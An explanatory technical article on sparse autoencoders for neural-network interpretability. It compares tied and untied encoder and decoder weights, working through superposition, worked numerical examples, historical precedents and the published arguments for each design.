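# Tied and untied encoder and decoder weights in sparse autoencoders

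## What a sparse autoencoder is and what tying its weights means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components chosen from thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each component stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a closing bracket. They use SAEs in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute.

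For each component, an SAE has one list of numbers that determines how strongly the component is present in the input, and another that it adds to the output when the component is present. Some early SAEs used the same list for both purposes, which is called having tied weights. Most current SAEs have untied weights, meaning that the two lists are separate and training can make them differ. The choice affects how accurately an SAE reproduces its input and may also affect whether its components match anything in the larger network.

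### Activations and superposition

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The values it computes along the way are called activations. SAE researchers mostly collect activations from one of two places.

The first is the residual stream, the vector that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. This vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open language models. The second is inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An MLP block multiplies the residual-stream vector by a weight matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce a vector that it adds to the residual stream. The entries after the nonlinear function are the MLP activations, and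 each entry is a neuron. One common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

A neuron usually responds to more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to look at single entries of a residual stream vector, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to the vector and undo it in the weights that follow, which would change the entries but not the model's behavior.

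Elhage and colleagues work instead with features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents as directions in its activation space. If feature $j$ has direction $w_j$ and is present with strength $a_j$, the activation is

$$x = \sum_j a_j w_j.$$

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using such directions, which makes some overlap unavoidable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum total overlap. For $d$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions, with $d > n$, the squared dot products between different vectors, counting each pair in both orders, add up to at least $d(d-n)/n$. For five directions in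 a plane, this minimum is 7.5, and directions pointing from the center of a regular pentagon to its vertices reach it.

The natural way to measure a feature is to take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, but every other active feature that overlaps with it adds a false contribution, called interference. In the pentagon example from *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), when two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, the dot product for either one is 1.31 instead of 1.

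Networks can tolerate this as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another. If only one is present, the dot products for the other two are negative, a ReLU removes them, and the reading is exact. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features.

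A researcher can record a trained network's activations $x$, but the directions and their strengths are both unknown. Estimating the two together is called dictionary learning. Classical methods search for the best-fitting sparse combination of directions for each input. An SAE replaces this search with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off.

### The untied form

Bricken and colleagues wrote down the version that most later work starts from. Take an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and choose a number $m$ of hidden units, usually much larger than $n$. The SAE computes

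$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The SAE first subtracts a learned offset $b_d$ from the activation. It then takes the dot product of the result with each of the $m$ rows of the encoder matrix $W_e$, adds the encoder bias $b_e$, and applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This gives a list $f$ of $m$ numbers, most of them zero in a well-trained SAE. To compute the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the SAE multiplies each column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ by the corresponding number in $f$, sums the scaled columns, and adds $b_d$ back.

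Each hidden unit is called a latent. The term distinguishes latents from the features of the network under study, because researchers still have to establish whether a latent matches a feature. Each latent has two vectors. Its row of $W_e$ is the encoder direction, whose dot product with the activation determines how strongly the latent fires. Its column of $W_d$ is the decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) calls these the "detector" and the "writer". The decoder directions form the dictionary, and researchers normally take them as estimates of the network's features.

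Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on a 512-neuron MLP layer, with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second term, $\|f\|_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' activations, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Researchers actually want a low L0, the number of active latents. But the L0 changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training, which is why they penalize the L1 instead.

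The substitute penalty also makes activations too small, an effect known as shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single latent that should have the value 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, where $f$ is the latent's activation. This loss is lowest at $f = 1/2$, so the penalty halves the activation without making anything sparser.

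The L1 penalty can also fall without the activations becoming any sparser. If every decoder direction is multiplied by ten and the encoder is scaled down so that every activation is a tenth of what it was, the reconstruction and the set of active latents stay the same, but the penalty falls by 90%. Training would push this as far as it could, so Bricken and colleagues, and later Rajamanoharan and colleagues, hold every decoder direction to length one. Penalizing each activation multiplied by the length of its decoder direction prevents this equally well, so unit length is a convention. Anthropic, the AI company where Bricken and colleagues work, later reported on its Transformer Circuits Thread that it had trained some SAEs with no constraint on decoder length.

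The weights in these equations are untied, meaning that nothing links $W_e$ to $W_d$. This is now the default. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE with two separate matrices without comment, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tying as something researchers do occasionally.

### The tied form

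Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a single matrix $M$:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\mathsf T} c.$$

Here $c$ corresponds to $f$, and the loss is the same squared error plus L1 penalty. The encoder is $M$ and the decoder is its transpose, the same table of numbers with rows and columns swapped. Row $i$ of $M$ is therefore both the encoder and decoder direction of latent $i$, and this stays true throughout training because updating one also updates the other.

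To see what this takes away, suppose that latent $i$ is meant to match feature $i$, and write $e_i$ for its encoder direction. Before the bias and the ReLU, the latent receives

$$e_i \cdot x = a_i\,(e_i \cdot w_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(e_i \cdot w_j).$$

The first term is signal and the sum is interference. In an untied SAE, training can adjust $e_i$ to make the unwanted dot products smaller while the decoder direction stays on $w_i$. In a tied SAE, a latent that writes $w_i$ also detects with $w_i$, so the angle between features $i$ and $j$ fixes its interference from feature $j$. The only other parameter specific to that latent is its entry in the bias $b$, which subtracts the same amount on every input.

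Tying also forces each encoder direction to have the same length as its decoder direction. Cunningham and colleagues hold the rows of $M$ to length one so that training can't lower the L1 penalty by lengthening them. The rows are also the encoder directions, so those have length one too. In an untied SAE with unit-length decoder directions, the encoder directions can have any length, so training can adjust how steeply each latent responds.

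Tying concerns only the two weight matrices, so it can be combined with different choices of bias and activation function. For example, *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ties the weights of an SAE that has a decoder offset and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input instead of using an L1 penalty.

The word "tied" also has three related meanings that differ from this one. Bricken and colleagues tie their biases, subtracting the same offset at the input that they add at the output, but their weights are untied. The "tied-weight" SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues shares weights between two halves of its encoder and has a separate decoder. In tied initialisation, the encoder and decoder start as transposes of each other but can diverge during training, so the trained SAE is untied.

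### One input through a tied SAE

Levine's pentagon is small enough to work through on paper. The activations have two entries, and the five rows of $M$ are unit vectors at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. These weights are set by hand to equal the feature directions, as if training had found the features perfectly.

Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, so that $x = (1, 0)$. The five dot products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. With no bias, the ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero but leaves latents 2 and 5 weakly active, although their features are absent. The L0 is 3 when it should be 1, and the L1 is 1.62. The decoder adds the three active directions, weighted by their activations, and outputs (1.19, 0), which overshoots the input.

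Adding a bias of −0.31 to every latent sets latents 2 and 5 to zero and reduces the L0 to 1. It also lowers latent 1 by 0.31, so the reconstruction becomes (0.69, 0) and the squared error increases. The table adds a second input, with features 1 and 2 both present at strength 1, and gives the loss for an L1 coefficient of 0.1.

| Features present | Bias | Active latents | L0 | L1 | Squared error | Loss |
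|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00, 0.31, 0.31 | 3 | 1.62 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1.31, 1.31 | 2 | 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.31 | 1.00, 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The bias lowers the loss on both inputs. For the pair, it subtracts exactly the 0.31 that each feature leaks into the other's latent. For the lone feature, nothing leaks into latent 1, so the subtraction there only removes signal.

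An untied SAE with the same dictionary could lengthen its encoder directions to 1.45 and lower its bias to −0.45. A feature that appears alone would then activate its latent at exactly 1 and leave every other latent at 0. When the pair appears together, each of its latents would activate at 1.45, which is worse than before. On data made up of just these two inputs, the change lowers the average loss once lone features outnumber pairs by about ten to one. A tied SAE with unit-length rows cannot make this change at any ratio.

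Cunningham and colleagues released their tied SAE in September 2023, and the machine learning conference ICLR published the paper as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). Bricken and colleagues published their untied SAE on 4 October 2023. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier report on which Cunningham and colleagues built, had already used separate matrices, with a free encoder and a unit-length decoder.

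## Why early sparse autoencoders tied their weights

In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues gave three reasons for tying the weights. They expected the direction that detects a feature and the direction that defines it to be the same or very similar. Tying also halves the memory an SAE needs, and it removes the question of whether to treat a latent's encoder vector or its decoder vector as the feature, because the two are the same. They also reported there that tying did no harm on residual stream data but sometimes reduced performance on MLP data.

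The earlier project they built on used an SAE with a separate encoder, so the choice to tie weights did not come from there. In that project's 2022 report from Conjecture, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested the SAE on artificial activations built from known directions, and the decoder's columns came close to those directions. An SAE could therefore recover features without tied weights, at least on toy data, so tying needs some other justification.

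### Precedents in older autoencoders

Machine learning researchers were already in the habit of tying weights. Bricken and colleagues, who untied their own, note that tying is common in autoencoders with one hidden layer.

An early precedent for tied weights is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a probabilistic network with visible units $v$ that hold the data and hidden units $h$ that describe it. An RBM assigns each combination of $v$ and $h$ an energy, $-h^{\mathsf T} W v$ plus bias terms, and lower energy means higher probability. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between hidden unit $i$ and visible unit $j$. Because the energy contains only one matrix, the weights are tied automatically, with $W$ used to infer $h$ from $v$ and $W^{\mathsf T}$ used to infer $v$ from $h$.

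In 2007, Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun's *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks* compared the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) with a non-probabilistic relative, the sparse encoding symmetric machine. Training an RBM means raising the energy of everything that is not data, which requires a computationally intensive approximation. According to *R250 Sparse Feature Learning*, a set of Cambridge course slides, the wish to avoid that calculation inspired the new machine. It produces sparse codes, and its encoder and decoder share one matrix. Researchers also often tied the weights of denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted copy, though tying was optional for these models.

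The exact form that Cunningham and colleagues used is at least a decade older than their paper. Johnson and Corcoran (2013), in *Switched linear coding with rectified linear autoencoders*, credit Xavier Glorot and colleagues with the autoencoder

$$\hat{x} = D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(D^{\mathsf T}x + b),$$

where $D$ is the decoder matrix. With $M = D^{\mathsf T}$ and an L1 penalty, this is the tied SAE. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, also tied their weights, but kept only the $k$ largest activations on each input instead of using a ReLU. Theorists studied the tied form too. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) analyses a tied ReLU autoencoder on data made from sparse, non-negative combinations of more directions than there are dimensions, which is what the superposition hypothesis says activations look like.

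These precedents show that tied autoencoders train well and produce useful codes, but they provide less evidence about whether a latent matches anything real. Makhzani and Frey, for instance, judged their autoencoder mainly by how well a classifier could use its codes to recognise handwritten digits and photographs of toys. The autoencoder beat denoising autoencoders and RBMs on that test, but a classifier can do well even with latents that people can't interpret.

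### When the transpose recovers every coefficient

The expectation that detecting and defining directions should match has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose the columns $d_1, \dots, d_m$ of $D$ are the true feature directions, all of length one, and that $x = Dz$ for some list $z$ of non-negative strengths. Multiplying by the transpose gives

$$D^{\mathsf T}x = D^{\mathsf T}D\,z.$$

The entries of $D^{\mathsf T}D$ are the dot products between pairs of directions. If the directions are orthonormal (length one and perpendicular to each other), this matrix is the identity and $D^{\mathsf T}x = z$. Using $D^{\mathsf T}$ as the encoder therefore recovers each feature's strength exactly.

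*Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explanatory blog post, uses this argument to justify Elhage and colleagues' decision to use the same matrix twice in their toy network. The network compresses a list of feature strengths into a shorter vector with a matrix $W$, then estimates the list from that vector using $W^{\mathsf T}$, a bias and a ReLU. This second step has the same form as a tied SAE's encoder. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that $W$ can't be orthonormal when there are more features than dimensions, but expect it to be "almost orthonormal".

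Makhzani and Frey write the reading as $z + Hz$, where $H = D^{\mathsf T}D - I$ contains only the overlaps, and treat $Hz$ as noise. For a dictionary of 1,024 directions in the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M, the lower bound on total overlap from the previous section implies a root-mean-square dot product between different directions of at least 0.031. Suppose the dictionary reaches this bound, 20 other features are active at strength 1, and positive and negative overlaps balance. The interference on a given latent is then typically about 0.14, compared with a signal of 1, and a threshold can remove most of it.

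The worst case is much less comfortable. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute dot product between two different directions, and let $k$ features be active, the strongest at $z_1$ and the weakest at $z_k$. Makhzani and Frey prove that the $k$ largest entries of $D^{\mathsf T}x$ belong to the right features if

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}.$$

With interference, an active feature's reading is at least $z_k - k\mu z_1$, and an absent feature's reading is at most $k\mu z_1$. The condition keeps the first bound at or above the second. In the 512-dimensional example, $\mu$ is at least 0.031, so even the best possible dictionary loses the guarantee when more than 15 equally strong features are active. If the strongest feature is four times as strong as the weakest, the limit is three. The transpose may still work beyond these limits, because the theorem assumes that every overlap causes as much interference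 as possible. But the theorem covers only which features are active, and the readings of their strengths can still be wrong.

With a ReLU, the transpose of a dictionary can also give an exact code when some directions are opposites. At most one of two opposite directions can have a positive dot product with a given input, and the ReLU sets the other's activation to zero. A dictionary of $n$ perpendicular directions and their negatives therefore has $2n$ latents, and its transpose still gives an exact code. Johnson and Corcoran found that training produced this arrangement when they fitted tied ReLU autoencoders with six latents to a three-dimensional cloud of points. Directions need to be perpendicular only for features that are active together, provided that no absent feature's direction has a positive dot product with the input.

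Tying also pushes training towards a dictionary whose transpose works well as an encoder. Suppose two latents have directions with a positive dot product $c$, neither has a bias, and the input is $d_1$. Both latents fire, the output is $d_1 + c\,d_2$, and the squared error is $c^2$. Training can reduce this error by moving the directions apart. Johnson and Corcoran describe tying as an implicit orthonormality constraint. Makhzani and Frey argue that once the reconstruction error reaches zero, the transpose must be selecting the right latents, so the overlaps between the learned directions must be small enough to allow this.

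That last argument applies poorly to language models, because the reconstruction error stays well above zero. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with their SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The pressure towards perpendicular directions can also do harm if the network's own features overlap, because moving the dictionary directions apart then moves them away from the features.

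### The transpose as the first step of a search

A second derivation reaches the tied encoder without assuming that the directions are perpendicular. Fix the dictionary and look for the best sparse code for a single input, by minimising

$$E(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0.$$

This is the SAE training loss for one input, with a factor of one half that only changes the scale of $\lambda$. Its gradient is

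$$\nabla E(z) = -D^{\mathsf T}(x - Dz) + \lambda\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Start from $z = 0$, where the gradient is $\lambda\mathbf{1} - D^{\mathsf T}x$. Take one step of size $\eta$ against it, then set any negative entries to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\eta(D^{\mathsf T}x - \lambda\mathbf{1})\big).$$

With $\eta = 1$, this is a tied encoder in which every latent has a bias of $-\lambda$. The transpose comes from differentiating the squared error, and the negative bias comes from the sparsity penalty. Johnson and Corcoran call this formula soft thresholding and point out that it equals a tied ReLU encoder with one shared bias. The SAE of Cunningham and colleagues is slightly more flexible because each latent has its own bias, as if each had its own sparsity penalty.

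Makhzani and Frey derive their encoder from a different search, called iterative thresholding with inversion, which also starts from $z = 0$. Each round adds $D^{\mathsf T}(x - Dz)$ to the current code, keeps the positions of the $k$ largest entries, and fits the values at those positions by least squares. The first round therefore picks positions using $D^{\mathsf T}x$ alone. A $k$-sparse autoencoder runs only this first round, without the least-squares step, and training adjusts the dictionary so that one round is enough.

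If the directions are orthonormal, one gradient step with $\eta = 1$ is also the last. The objective splits into a separate problem for each latent, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_i \cdot x - \lambda)$ solves each one exactly. If the directions overlap, later steps matter. They apply

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z + D^{\mathsf T}(x - Dz) - \lambda\mathbf{1}\big),$$

and the term $-D^{\mathsf T}Dz$ subtracts what the active latents already account for. A single step from zero can't do this, because no latent is active yet.

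The pentagon from the previous section shows the difference. Only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Step | Latent 1 | Latents 2 and 5 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |

The code after step 5 is the exact minimum. The tied encoder's output is the code after step 1, in which two latents are active even though their features are absent. The full search sets both to zero and keeps latent 1 at 0.90, whereas the bias of −0.31 in the previous section cut it to 0.69.

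The step size $\eta$ is another limitation. A step of 1 works on this input, but for the pentagon the standard convergence guarantee requires a step below 0.8. A smaller $\eta$ would make the encoder directions shorter than the decoder directions, which tied weights don't allow.

So the derivation supports the transpose as a sensible first guess for any dictionary, but as the best choice only for a nearly orthonormal one. Some untied SAEs still start from the transpose. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* initializes the decoder to the encoder's transpose, so that each latent's encoder and decoder directions match when training starts.

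### How a network reads its own features

A coauthor has attributed another argument to Hoagy Cunningham, without endorsing it. The argument is that an MLP probably extracts a feature with a simple dot product, which a tied encoder resembles more closely than an untied one.

The first half of the argument has good support. Each MLP neuron starts with a dot product between the residual stream and the neuron's input weights. Elhage and colleagues argue that this is one reason to expect features to be directions, because a neuron in the next layer can detect a direction in a single step. Bricken and colleagues favoured SAEs for a related reason. They worried that a more powerful search might recover features that the network itself cannot read, so they preferred a method about as powerful as an MLP layer. By that standard, the extra steps in the table above might be a fault.

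But an untied encoder also uses one dot product per latent, so the argument favours tying only if the network reads each feature along that feature's own direction. It should do so when interference is equally strong in every direction. Suppose an activation contains $a\,w$, a feature of strength $a$ with unit direction $w$, plus interference of this kind. A detector $e$ of length one picks up a signal of $a\,(e \cdot w)$, and the same amount of interference whichever way it points. The signal is largest when $e = w$, so the best linear detector, known in engineering as a matched filter, is the feature's own direction.

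The result assumes that features interfere with each other evenly. When some features overlap much more than others, a detector tilted away from the feature's own direction does better, and a network can learn such input weights for its own neurons. The resemblance to an MLP therefore supports a one-step encoder more strongly than it supports a tied one.

### One vector for measuring and editing

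The footnote's third reason, that tying removes ambiguity, also has a precedent in Elhage and colleagues. They used the transpose in their toy network partly to make clear which direction corresponds to a feature.

The question matters because researchers use SAE directions for several purposes. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, studied how a model completes a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to Bob. They ran the model on the same sentence with a different recipient, recorded the latents' activations $\bar{c}_j$, and edited the residual stream of the original sentence:

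$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\,f_j.$$

Here $F$ is the set of latents they chose to edit, $c_j$ is the activation on the original sentence, and $f_j$ is the latent's direction. The encoder determines the size of each edit, and the decoder determines its direction. They also compared features in different layers by the angle between their directions, and in an untied SAE this angle could depend on whether they took the directions from the encoder or the decoder.

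Tying makes measuring and editing consistent. If latent $j$ has encoder direction $e_j$ and unit-length decoder direction $d_j$, adding $\delta d_j$ to an activation changes the latent's encoder dot product by $\delta\,(e_j \cdot d_j)$. In a tied SAE the two directions are the same, so the change is exactly $\delta$, but in an untied SAE it can be larger or smaller. In both designs, the edit also changes the dot products of other latents whose encoder directions overlap with $d_j$.

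Researchers can decide which direction to call the feature's without tying the weights, and they usually choose the decoder direction. They then also have to check whether the latent fires when the feature its decoder direction represents is present. A tied SAE can fail this check too if interference is strong enough, but not because its encoder and decoder directions differ.

### The memory saving

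The memory argument is simple arithmetic. Bricken and colleagues consider an SAE for an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and 100 times as many latents. That is one million latents, each with an encoder direction of 10,000 numbers and a decoder direction of the same length:

$$2 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 20\ \text{billion weights}.$$

Tying removes one of the two matrices and leaves 10 billion weights. The biases add only about a million numbers. At four bytes per weight, the untied SAE takes up 80 gigabytes and the tied one 40. Training needs more memory because Adam, the usual optimiser, stores two running averages for each weight in addition to its gradient. That brings the totals to about 320 and 160 gigabytes, not counting activations. Tying doesn't halve the computation, since each input still goes through one multiplication by $M$ and another by $M^{\mathsf T}$.

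Cunningham and colleagues worked at a far smaller scale. For the 1,024-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-410M, a dictionary with twice as many latents as dimensions has 2.1 million weights if tied and 4.2 million if untied. Their training runs took less than an hour on a single GPU, so memory is very unlikely to have limited any single run. Tying saves a useful amount of memory in a large SAE, and a researcher could use it for a bigger dictionary. In the 10,000-neuron example, a tied SAE with two million latents has as many weights as an untied one with one million.

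## The case for separate encoder and decoder weights

Bricken and colleagues explain why they untied the weights in an appendix section called "Decoder Weights Not Tied". In their trained SAEs, the encoder was not the transpose of the decoder. Latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that were further apart, which they describe as "cleverly offset to increase representational capacity". They say this offset stops a latent from firing on features that merely resemble its own, and lets one matrix multiplication do part of the work of an iterative search.

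### Three latents for base64

One example involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with 64 ordinary characters. Six spaces, for instance, become ICAgICAg. An SAE with 512 latents had a single latent for base64 text. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that decode to readable text.

The three decoder directions are close together, probably because the features have nearly the same effect on the model's output. The letter and digit latents both make further base64 tokens more likely. The main difference is that the digit latent raises the probability of digit tokens much less, since the tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token.

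In a tied SAE, the digit latent would have to detect digits with nearly the same vector that the letter latent uses to detect letters, so both latents would tend to fire on both digits and letters. In the untied SAE, the encoder directions of the three latents are still similar, but Bricken and colleagues found that they are further apart than the decoder directions.

They suspect that such clusters are common. Their earlier toy models had led them to expect features to spread out evenly, but the directions they found in a real language model clump into groups of related features. If that is typical, many latents have close neighbours whose features they should not activate on. Consistent with this, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that, across a whole dictionary, a latent's encoder and decoder directions were less alike the closer its nearest neighbour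 was.

In the appendix, Bricken and colleagues give no figures for the tilt and do not compare their SAE with a tied one. They describe the support for their design choices as "intuition and anecdotal evidence".

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher from outside Anthropic, stated the general principle in a comment published with the paper. The encoder detects a feature, so its best direction minimizes interference from similar features while still picking up the feature itself. The decoder represents the feature, so it should use the feature's own direction, even if other features overlap with it. In an SAE Nanda had trained on another one-layer model, the two directions were moderately different, with a median cosine similarity of 0.5.

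### Two features that overlap

Two features in a plane are enough to show the difference. Let their directions be

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

Suppose two features have directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, each of length one, with a dot product of 0.6. Only one feature is present at a time, always at strength 1. If an SAE has tied weights equal to these directions, then on the input $d_1$, latent 1 activates at 1 and latent 2 activates at 0.6, although feature 2 is absent.

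A negative bias can reduce the false reading, but it reduces the true one by the same amount. The table shows the results for the input $d_1$. The results for $d_2$ are the same with the two latents swapped.

| Encoder | Bias | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Tied | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.072 |
| Tied | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Untied | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

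A bias of −0.6 sets latent 2 to zero but leaves latent 1 at 0.4, so the error is as large as with no bias. A bias of −0.3 gives the lowest error that a shared bias can reach, but both latents stay active. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) derives a formula that explains this value. In a tied SAE with unit-length directions, the bias that balances the interference on latent i is minus the sum, over every other latent j, of the overlap between i and j times j's average activation while i is active. Here the overlap is 0.6 and the other latent averages 0.5, which gives −0.3. This bias removes the average interference, but the interference on a particular input can be well above or below the average.

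The last row of the table uses the encoder directions

$$e_1 = (1, -0.75), \qquad e_2 = (0, 1.25).$$

Each encoder vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's direction and 0 with the other's. The decoder directions are still $d_1$ and $d_2$, so a single active latent gives an exact reconstruction. The decoder directions are 53° apart and the encoder directions are 127° apart, which is an extreme version of the tilt in the base64 latents.

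Longer encoder vectors could also handle these inputs without any tilt. If the tied directions are multiplied by 2.5 and the bias is −1.5, the input $d_1$ gives readings of 1 and 0. But this works only at strength 1. At strength 0.5 neither latent fires, and at strength 2 the readings are 3.5 and 1.5. The tilted encoder gives correct readings at every strength, including when both features are present.

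The example also shows why researchers who untie the weights usually treat the decoder direction as the feature. Feature 1 does not involve the second coordinate, so the second entry of $e_1$, −0.75, is there only to cancel feature 2. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make this point about SAEs in general, citing earlier work by Haufe and colleagues on detectors whose weights reflect more than the signal of interest. They call the encoder "discriminative" and the decoder "generative", and don't expect encoder directions to represent features cleanly.

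### Part of a search in one multiplication

Bricken and colleagues' second explanation is that the encoder learns an "amortized, linear approximation" to a sparse coding algorithm with several nonlinear steps. "Amortized" means that the SAE does the work of the search once, during training, instead of repeating it for every input.

The two-feature example makes this concrete. Let $D$ have $d_1$ and $d_2$ as its columns. A tied encoder computes $D^{\mathsf T}x$, the first step of a gradient search. If the sparsity penalty and the ReLU are left out, the second step gives

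$$z^{(2)} = D^{\mathsf T}x + D^{\mathsf T}(x - DD^{\mathsf T}x) = (2I - D^{\mathsf T}D)\,D^{\mathsf T}x.$$

This is still a fixed matrix times $x$, so an encoder could hold that matrix and compute both steps at once. Its first row is

$$2d_1 - (d_1 + 0.6\,d_2) = d_1 - 0.6\,d_2 = (0.64, -0.48),$$

which is already perpendicular to $d_2$. With more steps the row converges to (1, −0.75), the untied encoder direction from the table. A tied SAE can't use this row as an encoder direction without also using it as a decoder direction.

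The shortcut omits the ReLU between steps, so a fixed encoder makes the same subtractions on every input, whether or not they are needed. A full search subtracts only what the active latents account for.

Research on sparse coding had studied free encoder matrices before people applied SAEs to language models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, analysed networks whose layers each perform one step of a search:

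$$z^{(k+1)} = \eta\big(z^{(k)} + W^{\mathsf T}(x - Dz^{(k)})\big).$$

Here $D$ is a known dictionary, $\eta$ shrinks every entry towards zero and sets the small ones to zero, and training sets the matrix $W$ and the amount of shrinkage separately for each layer. With $z^{(0)} = 0$, the first layer computes $\eta(W^{\mathsf T}x)$, which is an untied encoder. Setting $W$ to a multiple of $D$ gives the ordinary search. Chen and colleagues prove that if the codes are sparse enough and there is no noise, some choice of these parameters makes the error shrink exponentially with the number of layers. The ordinary search generally converges much more slowly until the set of nonzero entries stops changing.

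One can also calculate a good $W$ directly from the dictionary. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a method called analytic LISTA, which requires each column of $W$ to have a dot product of 1 with its own dictionary direction and makes its dot products with the others as small as possible. If the directions have unit length, $W = D$ meets the requirement, but so do many other matrices. In the two-feature example, the best columns of $W$ are $e_1$ and $e_2$. Analytic LISTA performs as well as the networks that learn $W$, although it trains only two numbers per layer. This suggests that the overlaps between dictionary directions mostly determine what a good encoder should be.

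These results assume a known dictionary and a network with several layers (16 in Chen and colleagues' simulations). An SAE has only one layer and must also learn its dictionary, so the proofs don't apply to it directly.

### Where tilting the encoder does not help

Some overlaps between features do no harm when the weights are tied. In Shi and colleagues' example, three unit vectors $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only one feature is present at a time, its interference with the other two is negative, and the ReLU removes all of it.

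The tied SAE makes errors when two features are present together. The input $d_1 + d_2$ gives readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the SAE recovers the right features at half their strength. An untied encoder can correct this for one pair of features but not for every pair. Because the three directions add up to zero, any encoder direction with a dot product of 1 with $d_1$ has dot products with $d_2$ and $d_3$ that add up to −1. If latent 1 ignores feature 2, its dot product with $d_3$ must be −1, so its reading is zero whenever features 1 and 3 are equally strong. Costa and Tolooshams make the more general point that each set of active features has its own ideal encoder, and an SAE has to use one compromise for all of them.

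A similar limit applies whenever there are more features than dimensions. For $m$ features in $n$ dimensions, the matrix $W_eW_d$ lists how strongly each latent responds to each feature's direction. To remove all interference, this matrix would have to be the identity, which has rank $m$, but $W_eW_d$ has rank at most $n$. If every latent responds to its own feature with exactly 1, the squared responses to other features, summed over all latents, total at least $m(m-n)/n$.

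This is the same minimum that Shi and colleagues gave for the overlaps within a dictionary. Untying therefore can't do better than a tied SAE whose directions are spread as evenly as possible. In the regular pentagon, tilting an encoder direction away from one neighbour moves it towards the other, and the transpose already has the smallest possible total overlap. Untying helps when the directions are unevenly spread, because the encoder can make up for some of the crowding, so the argument for it depends heavily on Bricken and colleagues' observation that features clump.

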